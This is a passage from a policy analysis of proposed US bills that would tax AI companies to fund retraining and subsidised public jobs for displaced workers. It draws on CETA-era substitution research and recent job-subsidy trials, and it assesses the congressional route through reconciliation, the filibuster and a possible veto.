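The programme could reach more people by giving everyone individual help first and reserving full places for those who needed a new occupation. If that help cost $1,000 a person (another invented figure), a tenth of the $1.18 billion would help 118,000 people. The rest would still fund about 24,500 full places, 2,700 fewer than if all the money went on training.

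## Paying governments to hire displaced workers

The outline Axios reported would also subsidize state and local governments that hire displaced workers and require the federal government to retrain workers for agency jobs. Subsidies can put people in work within months, but some of the money usually pays for staff governments would have employed anyway. The retraining requirement would help few people unless agencies also had jobs to offer them.

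### What a new job really costs

Governments can use a hiring subsidy to pay for workers they would have hired anyway, which economists call fiscal substitution. If a city hires 100 workers with a federal subsidy of $50,000 each, but would have hired 40 people with its own money, the $5 million subsidy has created 60 jobs at $83,333 each, two-thirds more than the apparent cost.

| Share the city would have hired anyway | New jobs per 100 subsidised | Cost of each new job |
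|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | $55,556 |
| 25% | 75 | $66,667 |
| 40% | 60 | $83,333 |
| 60% | 40 | $125,000 |
| 80% | 20 | $250,000 |

The city also keeps the $2 million it had planned to spend on those 40 people. *Public Service Employment* (Cook, Adams and Rawlins, 1985) estimated that local governments in a 1970s federal jobs programme used about 40% of such savings to avoid tax rises, and put just under a quarter each into other spending and reserves. Some of the money therefore supported jobs elsewhere, but those jobs did not necessarily go to the unemployed.

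### The public service jobs of the 1970s

That programme operated under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973 (CETA). The federal government paid the wages, and state and local governments chose the workers. Enrolment rose from roughly 300,000 in May 1977 to 755,000 in April 1978, equivalent to about 1.3 million people as a share of today's labour force. The workers staffed libraries, repaired roads, controlled rats and delivered meals to elderly people.

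At first, cities could hire almost anyone who had been out of work for 30 days. They chose people much like their regular staff, which led many in Congress to suspect that cities were moving their payrolls onto the federal budget. In 1976 Congress required many new recruits to work on separate projects lasting no more than a year, and reserved more places for the long-term unemployed. In 1978 it tightened the limits on pay, restricted how long people could stay and required formal training.

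Researchers never agreed on how much substitution took place. The economists George Johnson and James Tomola produced the highest estimates, using data up to 1975. The Congressional Budget Office paper *Effects of Eliminating Public Service Employment* (McLaughlin, 1981) reviewed the early studies and made its own assumption about substitution in the later programme.

| Estimate | Share that replaced local spending |
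|---|---|
| Johnson and Tomola | 0% after three months, 58% after a year, 100% after 18 months |
| Another economist's reworking of their data | 0% to 80% after a year, depending on the assumptions |
| McLaughlin, early programme | 50% to 60% |
| McLaughlin, later programme | 20% to 50% (assumed) |
| Cook and colleagues, field research in 40 places | 18% in July 1977, falling to 11% in December 1980 |
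| Cook and colleagues, payrolls of 30 large cities | 70% in 1977, 23% in 1978, 29% in 1979 |

Johnson and Tomola compared the number of subsidised jobs with total state and local employment. That method overstates substitution because it misses jobs that cities passed on to nonprofit organisations, which employed a quarter of the subsidised workers by December 1977. For the field research, academics based near each site examined budgets, interviewed officials and judged what would have happened to the jobs without federal money.

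Those judgements are the weak point of the low estimates. In December 1979, the researchers classed 35% of the jobs as existing services that a government would otherwise have cut, and counted them as new jobs. But a mayor hoping to keep a grant has a reason to say that cuts are coming. If governments would have kept all those services without the grants, substitution would have been 49% instead of 14%. The true figure was probably between the two.

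Ellwood and Welty reviewed many such programmes in *Public Service Employment and Mandatory Work* and concluded that careful design could keep substitution near 25%. A drafter could reasonably aim for that rate but budget for a higher one. Cook and colleagues suspected that substitution would have risen over time if Congress had stopped changing the rules, which is a concern for a permanent programme like the one Schatz seems to have in mind.

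People who took these jobs in 1976 earned about $300 a year more over the next two years than they otherwise would have, a modest gain of roughly 6%. About a third of those who left found other work immediately, and another third found it within a year, according to McLaughlin.

By 1981, when President Reagan ended the programme, few local officials defended it. The 1978 rules had directed the jobs to people with greater needs but also made the workers less useful to the governments hiring them. One suburban county reported that the permitted wages were too low to create jobs in sanitation, utilities or protective services. Cook and colleagues concluded that public service jobs were a poor fit for people without basic skills but useful for those displaced by technological or economic change. This conclusion is encouraging for Schatz's plan, but it rests more on the researchers' judgement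 than on any measurement of displaced workers' later earnings.

### The welfare emergency fund of 2009 and 2010

The next large expansion came through the welfare system. The Recovery Act of 2009 created a $5 billion emergency fund that repaid states 80% of their increased spending on certain kinds of help for poor families, including subsidised jobs. States used about $1.3 billion of it to place roughly 260,000 people in these jobs before the fund expired in September 2010. About half were young people, many of them hired for the summer.

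These subsidies came to about $5,000 per person, so they either lasted much less than a year or covered much less than a full salary. States set their own terms, and many of the employers were private firms. Mississippi's scheme at first paid the whole wage, then reduced its share over about six months, with employers paying the rest.

The fund showed that states could still create subsidised jobs quickly when the federal government paid most of the cost. It provides less evidence on whether the jobs were new or led to better work. *More Lessons Learned From 50 Years of Subsidized Employment Programs* (Grant and Cooper, 2023) lists the Florida and Mississippi schemes among those without a rigorous evaluation. Unemployment was still about 9.5% when the funding expired, and many states closed or shrank their schemes.

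### What happened when the subsidy ended

Better evidence comes from two federal projects launched in 2010, which tested 13 programmes in randomised trials. *Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?* (Cummings and Bloom, 2020) found that almost all the programmes raised employment and earnings in the first year. About half still did in the second year, and four continued to raise earnings after that.

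Much of the early gain came from the subsidised jobs themselves. Programmes that placed people in temporary jobs, often at nonprofit organisations, had the largest effects in the first two years but no clear advantage afterwards.

*Effects of the Subsidized and Transitional Employment Demonstration on Earnings* (Cummings, 2023) followed seven of the programmes for six to eight years. Three produced a statistically clear gain in total earnings. The largest was in San Francisco, where people offered the programme earned $17,925 (17%) more than the control group over seven years. The gains in Los Angeles and New York were 10% and 8% over eight years.

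The San Francisco programme subsidised jobs with private employers, but only a quarter of its participants ever worked in one. Interviews suggest that the programme found them better jobs, with higher pay and more chance of promotion. Subsidising dead-end jobs might therefore do little for workers' later careers, even if it placed more people.

These results may not carry over to Schatz's displaced workers, because the trials served people with substantial barriers to employment. The seven Labor Department trials, described in Abt Global's *ETJD* (2018), were for people recently released from prison and low-income parents behind on child support. Gains were typically largest among participants who were hardest to employ. A claims clerk with ten years' experience would be more likely to find work without help, so a subsidised job might add less to her later earnings.

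Cummings and Bloom found that one programme's benefits to society exceeded its costs and that the same may be true of three others. They thought it unlikely that any had saved the government money.

### Drafting the subsidy

**Share of wages.** Suppose a public job pays $40,000 a year. Payroll tax adds $3,060 and health coverage adds $8,400, bringing the cost to $51,460. Under the invented schedule, a company with $30 billion of AI revenue would pay $1.18 billion a year in tax. The table shows how many such jobs that amount could support.

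| Federal share | Federal cost per job | Jobs supported | Substitution rate that leaves 18,300 new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $51,460 | 22,900 | 20% |
| 75% | $38,595 | 30,600 | 40% |
| 50% | $25,730 | 45,900 | 60% |

A half subsidy would create more new jobs than a full one unless it led to much more substitution, which it might well do. A city that has to pay $25,730 for each worker will tend to use the subsidy for jobs it already planned to fill, and a city in financial trouble may not be able to take part.

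The bill could pay the full cost of hiring displaced workers where governments are under severe financial pressure, and less elsewhere. In December 1979, Cook and colleagues estimated substitution, the use of federal money for work that governments would otherwise have funded themselves, at 6% in governments under extreme financial pressure and 31% in those under moderate pressure. The first figure depends heavily on their judgement about which services those governments would have cut without the money.

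A year would be a reasonable starting point for the subsidy, with the amount falling in the second half. Grant and Cooper, who favour subsidised jobs, found that programmes with subsidies lasting more than 14 weeks most consistently raised later employment and earnings. Those programmes may have differed in other ways, but very short placements also give people little time to learn the work. The employer would have to decide before the subsidy ended whether the job was worth keeping. A subsidy with no end date would make it easier for a city to treat the money as part of its ordinary budget.

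**Kinds of work.** Construction projects are slow to start and spend much of their money on materials and equipment. *Countercyclical Job Creation Programs of the Post-World War II Era* (Levine, 2003) found that public service jobs usually begin sooner and produce more jobs per dollar. Caring for elderly people, helping in classrooms and maintaining parks would all qualify.

Limiting the subsidy to special projects makes substitution harder, because the city was not already paying for them. But it also makes the work more likely to end when the grant does. Critics of CETA complained of "make-work, dead-end" jobs, and a former payroll officer who spends a year on an unnecessary survey will have little to show a new employer. Allowing the subsidy to fund ordinary services, but requiring the city to show that it is expanding them, would be harder to police but probably better for the worker.

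Subsidised workers should receive the normal rate for the job, so that a city cannot use them to undercut its regular staff. Congress could still cap the federal contribution and let the city pay the rest. Cook and colleagues found no relation between such top-ups and the use of subsidised workers in place of regular staff, and some places were willing to create a job only if they could pay enough to attract a suitable person.

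**Replacing existing staff.** The obvious rule is to forbid a city from laying off employees and hiring subsidised workers in their place. By December 1977, the field researchers found almost no cases of governments laying off staff and rehiring them on federal money, although Levine reports that Congress tightened CETA partly because it believed this was widespread. Two-thirds of the substitution the researchers identified was in jobs that employers would otherwise have filled at their own expense.

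Neither a ban on layoffs nor a rule requiring a city to keep its own payroll at last year's level would protect jobs the city had planned but not yet filled. A city with 1,000 employees and plans to hire 40 more could cancel those hires, take the subsidy and still comply with both rules. The bill could instead compare hiring with the city's earlier budget plans, limit subsidised workers to a small share of each department, and pay for independent checks.

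Sending more of the jobs to nonprofit organisations would also reduce substitution. In December 1979, the substitution rate was 7% in nonprofits and 20% in the governments running the programme. It was highest in rural areas, at 31%. One rural county used federally funded workers for an ambulance service that state law already required it to provide.

### The Work Protection Administration

Casar's bill contains the most detailed current plan for public jobs. His tax on AI tokens or revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. It is named after the Works Progress Administration, which employed more than 3 million people at its peak in the 1930s. The new agency would award grants to state, local and tribal governments, schools, colleges, unions and nonprofit organisations.

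According to PRIA, grant recipients would have to hire adults for at least 30 hours a week and pay at least the applicable minimum wage. They would also have to provide health cover comparable to what federal employees receive and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. The grants could support 17 kinds of work, including child care, housing, conservation and local news. A human would have to perform each job's main duties. Up to 20% of the fund could go to existing federal training programmes each year.

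The benefits are generous compared with the minimum pay. Someone working 30 hours a week at $15 an hour would earn $23,400 a year. If family health cover cost $27,000 and the employer paid about 70% of it, as the federal government does for its staff, the employer's share would add roughly $19,000 to the cost of each job. The cover would attract parents who had lost their insurance, but the same budget would fund fewer jobs.

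A 3% tax on the latest run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise $3.93 billion. If a fifth of that went to training, the rest would support about 61,000 jobs at the illustrative cost of $51,460 per job.

The bill would give priority to permanent jobs, which are better for workers but hard to fund from a volatile tax. If AI revenue fell by 40%, the tax rate would have to rise from 3% to 5% to fund the same jobs. Tying the rate to unemployment might not help, because AI revenue can fall without unemployment rising.

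Competitive grants may also be slow. CETA distributed money largely according to local unemployment, which let governments start hiring without first competing for grants. Applications would make it easier for officials to reject wasteful projects, but they would favour places with experienced grant writers over places with the most layoffs. Schatz could distribute most of the money by formula and reserve competition for larger or unusual projects.

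PRIA's summary doesn't mention a rule against replacing existing staff, so anyone using the bill as a model would need to check its text for one. Casar's office lists the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees as a supporter of the bill, and its members would have good reason to insist on such a rule.

### Whether federal agencies have posts to fill

Federal agencies have lost many staff but do not necessarily have vacancies. By early 2026, federal employment, including postal workers, had fallen by about 330,000, or 11%, from its October 2024 peak, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of the reduction was deliberate. The Trump administration froze hiring in January 2025 and offered staff paid leave if they agreed to resign. In October 2025 it ordered agencies to have committees of senior officials approve new hires.

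If agencies refilled a tenth of the lost posts with displaced workers, they would hire 33,000 people, less than 4% of the nearly 870,000 who lose long-held jobs in an ordinary year. Refilling every post would help many more, but agencies could do it only once, and many of the jobs are for doctors, engineers or other specialists.

The Internal Revenue Service, which lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, is a plausible place to start. A claims clerk could learn to process tax returns fairly quickly, and the agency would need extra auditors to collect Schatz's tax. But AI may take over processing work too.

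A duty to retrain workers is also weaker than a duty to hire them. An administration that wanted a smaller workforce could run the courses, offer nobody a job and still comply. To prevent this, the bill would have to fund a stated number of jobs and require agencies to offer them to people who completed the training.

It would also need an exception to ordinary hiring rules, under which most applicants compete for each job and veterans receive preference. The existing Pathways Programs let agencies hire recent graduates for a training period and then make them permanent without another competition. Schatz could open a similar route for displaced workers and for graduates who never got a first job.

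### Public jobs or training

Casar argues in The American Prospect that during mass unemployment, training alone might be "like offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". Training cannot help much if there are too few jobs for the people who finish. A subsidised job pays a wage immediately and provides the public with a service.

The illustrative public job costs about $4,290 a month, close to the nine-month training package's cost of about $4,810 a month. The job is cheaper if substitution stays below about 11%. At 25%, each new job would cost roughly $5,720 a month. Some of that would return to the Treasury. When Congress was considering ending the CETA jobs, McLaughlin estimated that lower tax revenue and higher benefit payments would eventually offset 7% to 14% of the savings.

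Training has a better record of raising later earnings than subsidised jobs, at least in the strongest programmes that prepare workers for a specific industry. The gains from most subsidised jobs have faded. This matters more if AI has permanently reduced demand for a worker's old occupation, because a clerk could finish a year at the parks department and face the same shortage of clerical work.

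CETA's attempt to combine jobs with training went badly. After 1978, many participants wanted the jobs but saw little value in the short courses that came with them, and employers disliked rearranging schedules around classes. Cook and colleagues thought participants had learned more between 1976 and 1978, when training was a secondary aim and they were doing real jobs for employers who wanted them to succeed. A city could apply that lesson by hiring a displaced clerk as a trainee water-plant operator and paying for her licence, instead of giving her office work and sending her to an unrelated course.

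Paying private firms to hire would not avoid substitution. Cook and colleagues cite a government audit of an earlier tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, which found that about 70% of the workers firms received the credit for were employed before it was granted.

The case for public jobs is weakest when unemployment is low, because a large programme would draw some of its workers from private employers who also needed them. At 8% unemployment, many more of those workers would otherwise be idle than at November's rate of 4.0%. Schatz could therefore tie part of the hiring subsidy to his unemployment trigger. A small permanent programme would give cities time to learn the rules and prepare useful work. Extra money could then expand it as soon as unemployment rose, which would be faster than starting from nothing after two bad quarters.

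## Getting the bills through Congress

Schatz's tax bill would have to start in the House, go through a Senate committee he does not sit on and, under ordinary rules, win 60 votes in the Senate. Most of the plan could pass through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending bills by simple majority, but President Trump could still veto it. Neither bill is likely to become law before 2029 unless Trump supports it or many Republicans vote to override his veto.

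### The calendar and the new majorities

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, including the AI tax bills from Casar, Kelly and Sanders. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the 120th Congress, which runs until January 2029, but it will get a new number and start again in committee.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers. The table compares the seats each party held in August with the seats it will hold in January. The August figures come from *119th Congress Leadership and Health Care Committees of Jurisdiction* (2026), a guide to Congress from AAHKS, a surgeons' association.

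| Chamber | August 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 53 Republicans, 47 Democrats | 56 Democrats, 44 Republicans |
| House | 218 Republicans, 212 Democrats, 1 independent, 4 vacancies | About 260 Democrats, about 175 Republicans |

The Senate figures for Democrats include two independents who sit with them.

### Why the tax has to start in the House

Under the Constitution, "All Bills for raising Revenue shall originate in the House of Representatives". The Senate may not start its own tax bill or add a tax to a House bill that raises no revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Origination Clause of the U.S. Constitution* (2024). But it can amend a House revenue bill in almost any way.

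Senators still introduce tax bills, as Kelly and Sanders did, to set out a plan and attract support. To pass one, the Senate can wait for a House revenue bill and replace its text. In 1982 it took a House tariff bill that would have reduced revenue and turned it into a major tax increase. The law faced more than 50 court challenges, but the Supreme Court reviewed none of them. Schatz could seek to replace the text of Casar's bill if the House passed it in the new Congress, or that of a House tax bill on another subject.

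If the Senate sent the House its own AI tax, the House could pass a resolution to return it. This is called blue-slipping because the House traditionally prints the resolution on blue paper.

The Supreme Court defines a revenue bill more narrowly than the House does. In 1990 it held that a charge on convicted offenders did not make a law a revenue bill, because the money was for a crime victims' fund and not for the government in general. Schatz's tax would also pay for particular programmes, so a bill that started in the Senate might survive a lawsuit, but the Court left open what would happen if the people paying had no connection to the programme. AI companies could argue that they have no connection to some of the workers a universal retraining programme would admit, such as a payroll officer laid off after a merger, but they could not use this argument against a bill that started in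 the House.

### The Finance Committee and the cost estimate

A Senate bill normally goes to the committee responsible for its main subject, so a tax bill goes to the Finance Committee. According to the U.S. Senate's *Committee Assignments of the 119th Congress*, Schatz sits on neither that committee nor the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which handles most job training.

Wyden, Warner, Warren and Sanders all sit on the Finance Committee, according to the Office of Senator Mike Crapo's *Crapo Welcomes New Finance Committee Members*, and each has a competing plan. Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to become chairman in January, when he would decide which bills it takes up. Schatz would need to persuade Wyden to consider a tax on AI revenue alongside his own proposed tax on data centres. Schatz's new post as whip will help him count votes but gives him no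 control over the committee. Warren, Warner and Sanders will also be in the Democratic leadership, Stanton reported.

If the committee approved the bill, CBO would estimate its cost, using revenue figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation. An earlier estimate would be of limited use until Schatz had set the tax rates and defined AI revenue. Under reconciliation, the official figures can also determine whether parts of the plan are allowed in the bill.

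### The 60-vote threshold

Most bills need only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but opponents can prolong debate to prevent a final vote, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate normally takes 60 votes. Even with all 56 members of their caucus in favour, Democrats would need four Republican votes, according to Stevenson in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats*.

Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological centre. But the rewritten bill might also be far from what Democrats wanted. For Schatz, that could mean keeping the retraining programme and dropping the tax that pays for it.

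Democrats could weaken or abolish the filibuster by simple majority, but they probably won't. On 1 December they chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. Van Hollen had called for changes to the filibuster. Binder also doubts that Democrats would abolish it, because Trump could still veto their bills and a future Republican majority could also pass bills by simple majority.

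### What reconciliation could carry

Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution, which each chamber can pass by simple majority. It does not need the president's signature. The resolution instructs particular committees to change revenue or spending by set amounts. The committees write those changes, and the budget committees combine them into one bill. Senate debate on the bill is limited to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it.

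The Byrd rule limits what the bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, the Senate needs 60 votes to keep the provision.

Much would depend on the exact wording, but the rule would probably affect Schatz's plans as follows:

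| Part of the plan | Chance of surviving | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI revenue | Good | It raises revenue directly |
| Stipend and health benefits | Good, if the bill itself provides the money | Spending left to later annual budgets would not count |
| Subsidies for state and local hiring | Good for the money, mixed for the conditions | Some conditions might count as terms of the grant, others as separate policy |
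| Federal duty to retrain workers | Poor, unless tied to funded places | An order to agencies may have little direct budget effect |
| Orders to agencies and regulators in the unemployment bill | Very poor | They change how officials make decisions, not what the government spends |

Congress passed the tax on share buybacks through reconciliation in 2022, a recent precedent for a new excise tax on companies. But a large effect on the budget does not always qualify a provision for reconciliation. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian advised against including a $15 minimum wage, although CBO had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years.

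Making a rule a condition of federal funding can help get it allowed in a reconciliation bill. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to use reconciliation to stop states from regulating AI. They made the ban a condition of new federal broadband funding, and the parliamentarian allowed it, though senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Schatz could similarly make a ban on replacing existing city staff a condition of the hiring subsidy.

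The Byrd rule also makes permanent programmes harder to fund, because a committee's part of the bill cannot add to deficits after the period the bill covers, usually ten years. If the invented tax schedule raised $5.9 billion a year but the official net gain was $4.43 billion, a permanent programme that spent all the receipts would break the rule. Spending only the net amount would pay for about 102,000 training places a year instead of 136,000. Alternatively, Schatz could let the programme expire after ten years.

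Because the rule applies to each committee's part of the bill separately, a tax in the Finance Committee's part might not offset the cost of a training programme in the labour committee's part. Schatz could avoid this problem by placing the stipend under Finance, which handles unemployment insurance and was responsible for Trade Adjustment Assistance.

With only a simple majority required, Democrats could lose five of their own senators and still pass the bill by 51 to 49, but a sixth defection would defeat it. In November, Democrats won Republican seats in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, all states that Trump won in 2024. Some of these seven new senators might welcome a tax on large technology companies, but any six of them could block it by voting against the bill.

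### The unemployment bill's route

The unemployment bill, as reported, contains no tax, so it could start in the Senate. Its main difficulty is that it covers so much of the government. The Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee would be a natural place to send it, because the bill concerns how agencies work. But the Banking Committee would want a say over the Federal Reserve and housing loans, the Commerce Committee over transport rules, and the Agriculture Committee over farm loans. In the House, the Speaker could send it to several committees, any of which could delay or rewrite it.

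A narrower bill would be easier to pass. Schatz could begin with grant and loan programmes and leave regulators for later. As a member of the Appropriations Committee, he could also try to add instructions on employment to annual spending bills, which Congress has to pass to keep agencies running. Such instructions usually last only a year, so they would suit a trial better than a permanent trigger.

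None of these options avoids the 60-vote threshold. Automatic payments, if added to the bill, would be eligible for reconciliation. For example, the bill could pay states $10 billion once unemployment had exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. If estimators put the chance of that happening in a given year at 20%, they might count the expected cost for that year as $2 billion. Schatz would have to find money for payments that might never be made, but the bill could then pay for jobs as well as instruct agencies to consider them.

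### A presidential veto

Trump has promised to block Democrats' agenda with his veto, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). Using reconciliation would not prevent a veto, because the president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone voted, that would be 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Stevenson that such coalitions no longer looked inconceivable, particularly on proposals to return power from the president to Congress. Republicans are much less likely to join one for a new tax.

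Democrats might pass a bill anyway. Binder expects reconciliation to be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool" in the new Congress, and Wallach expects Democrats to pass some popular proposals to show voters what they would do after the 2028 election. Even a bill that Trump vetoed could help Schatz prepare, because it would produce an official revenue estimate and force Democrats to agree on what counts as AI revenue before the next president takes office in January 2029.

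### Where the votes are

Democrats have not agreed on what to tax. Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a cosponsor in late September, and the party had not united around one plan for AI's economic effects, Roll Call reported. Representative Greg Casar introduced his bill with two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, according to his office.

Wyden's unemployment insurance draft appears to have the strongest backing among Senate leaders, because Schumer and Warren released it with him. It would not conflict with a tax on AI revenue, so Schatz might do better to offer his tax to fund a joint package than to compete with Wyden's plan.

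Among Republicans, Rounds opposes taxing AI because he fears losing ground to China, while Josh Hawley of Missouri is more open to the idea. Roll Call reported in June that Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" and said lawmakers should consider other ways to make the companies work "for the public good". Those comments do not amount to endorsing a bill, and even if Hawley voted with Democrats, they would need three more Republicans.

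The parties agree more on cheaper measures. GovAI describes AI's effect on workers as a bipartisan concern, but the six bills in its survey focus on collecting data and supporting training. Axios reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has a bipartisan bill that would give companies a tax credit for training employees to use AI. It is easier for Republicans to support cutting companies' taxes to encourage training than raising taxes to pay for it. If Schatz wanted a law before 2029, he could propose a small retraining trial with ordinary funding and leave the tax for later.

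### The White House and the AI industry

Trump's veto threat covers the Democratic agenda in general, and his administration has shown some interest in giving the public a share of AI's profits. Axios reported that administration officials were already discussing government stakes in AI companies when Sanders announced his plan in June. But Trump could favour owning shares in the companies and still veto a tax on their revenue. After the elections, White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis said that Trump was willing to work with Democrats, but not on "radical left policies".

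AI companies are also divided. Amodei has not endorsed this tax, but his support for higher taxes would make it harder for opponents to claim that the whole industry is against such increases. Tahra Hoops of the Chamber of Progress, a policy group funded by technology companies, has likened the current proposals to throwing things at a wall to see what sticks. She would rather start with better data, such as the layoff reports proposed in Hawley and Warner's bill.

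The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger AI safeguards. Both groups have focused on regulation more than taxes, so their spending only partly indicates how they would respond to Schatz's bill. Still, a senator considering an AI tax would know that the industry could afford to fund an opponent.

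### Public opinion

Roll Call reported that 27% of respondents to an August 2026 Gallup survey worried that technology could make their job obsolete in the near future, and that this concern was more common among younger workers. Gallup's figure was 22% in 2023. These results suggest that concern is growing but that most people do not expect to need Schatz's programmes themselves.

Worry about jobs is also weak evidence of support for a tax. People might favour taxing AI companies to help laid-off workers but change their minds if the poll question mentioned higher prices. A fair question would mention both the help and the higher prices, for example: "Would you support or oppose a 3% tax on large AI companies' revenue to retrain people who lose their jobs, if it made AI services slightly more expensive?"
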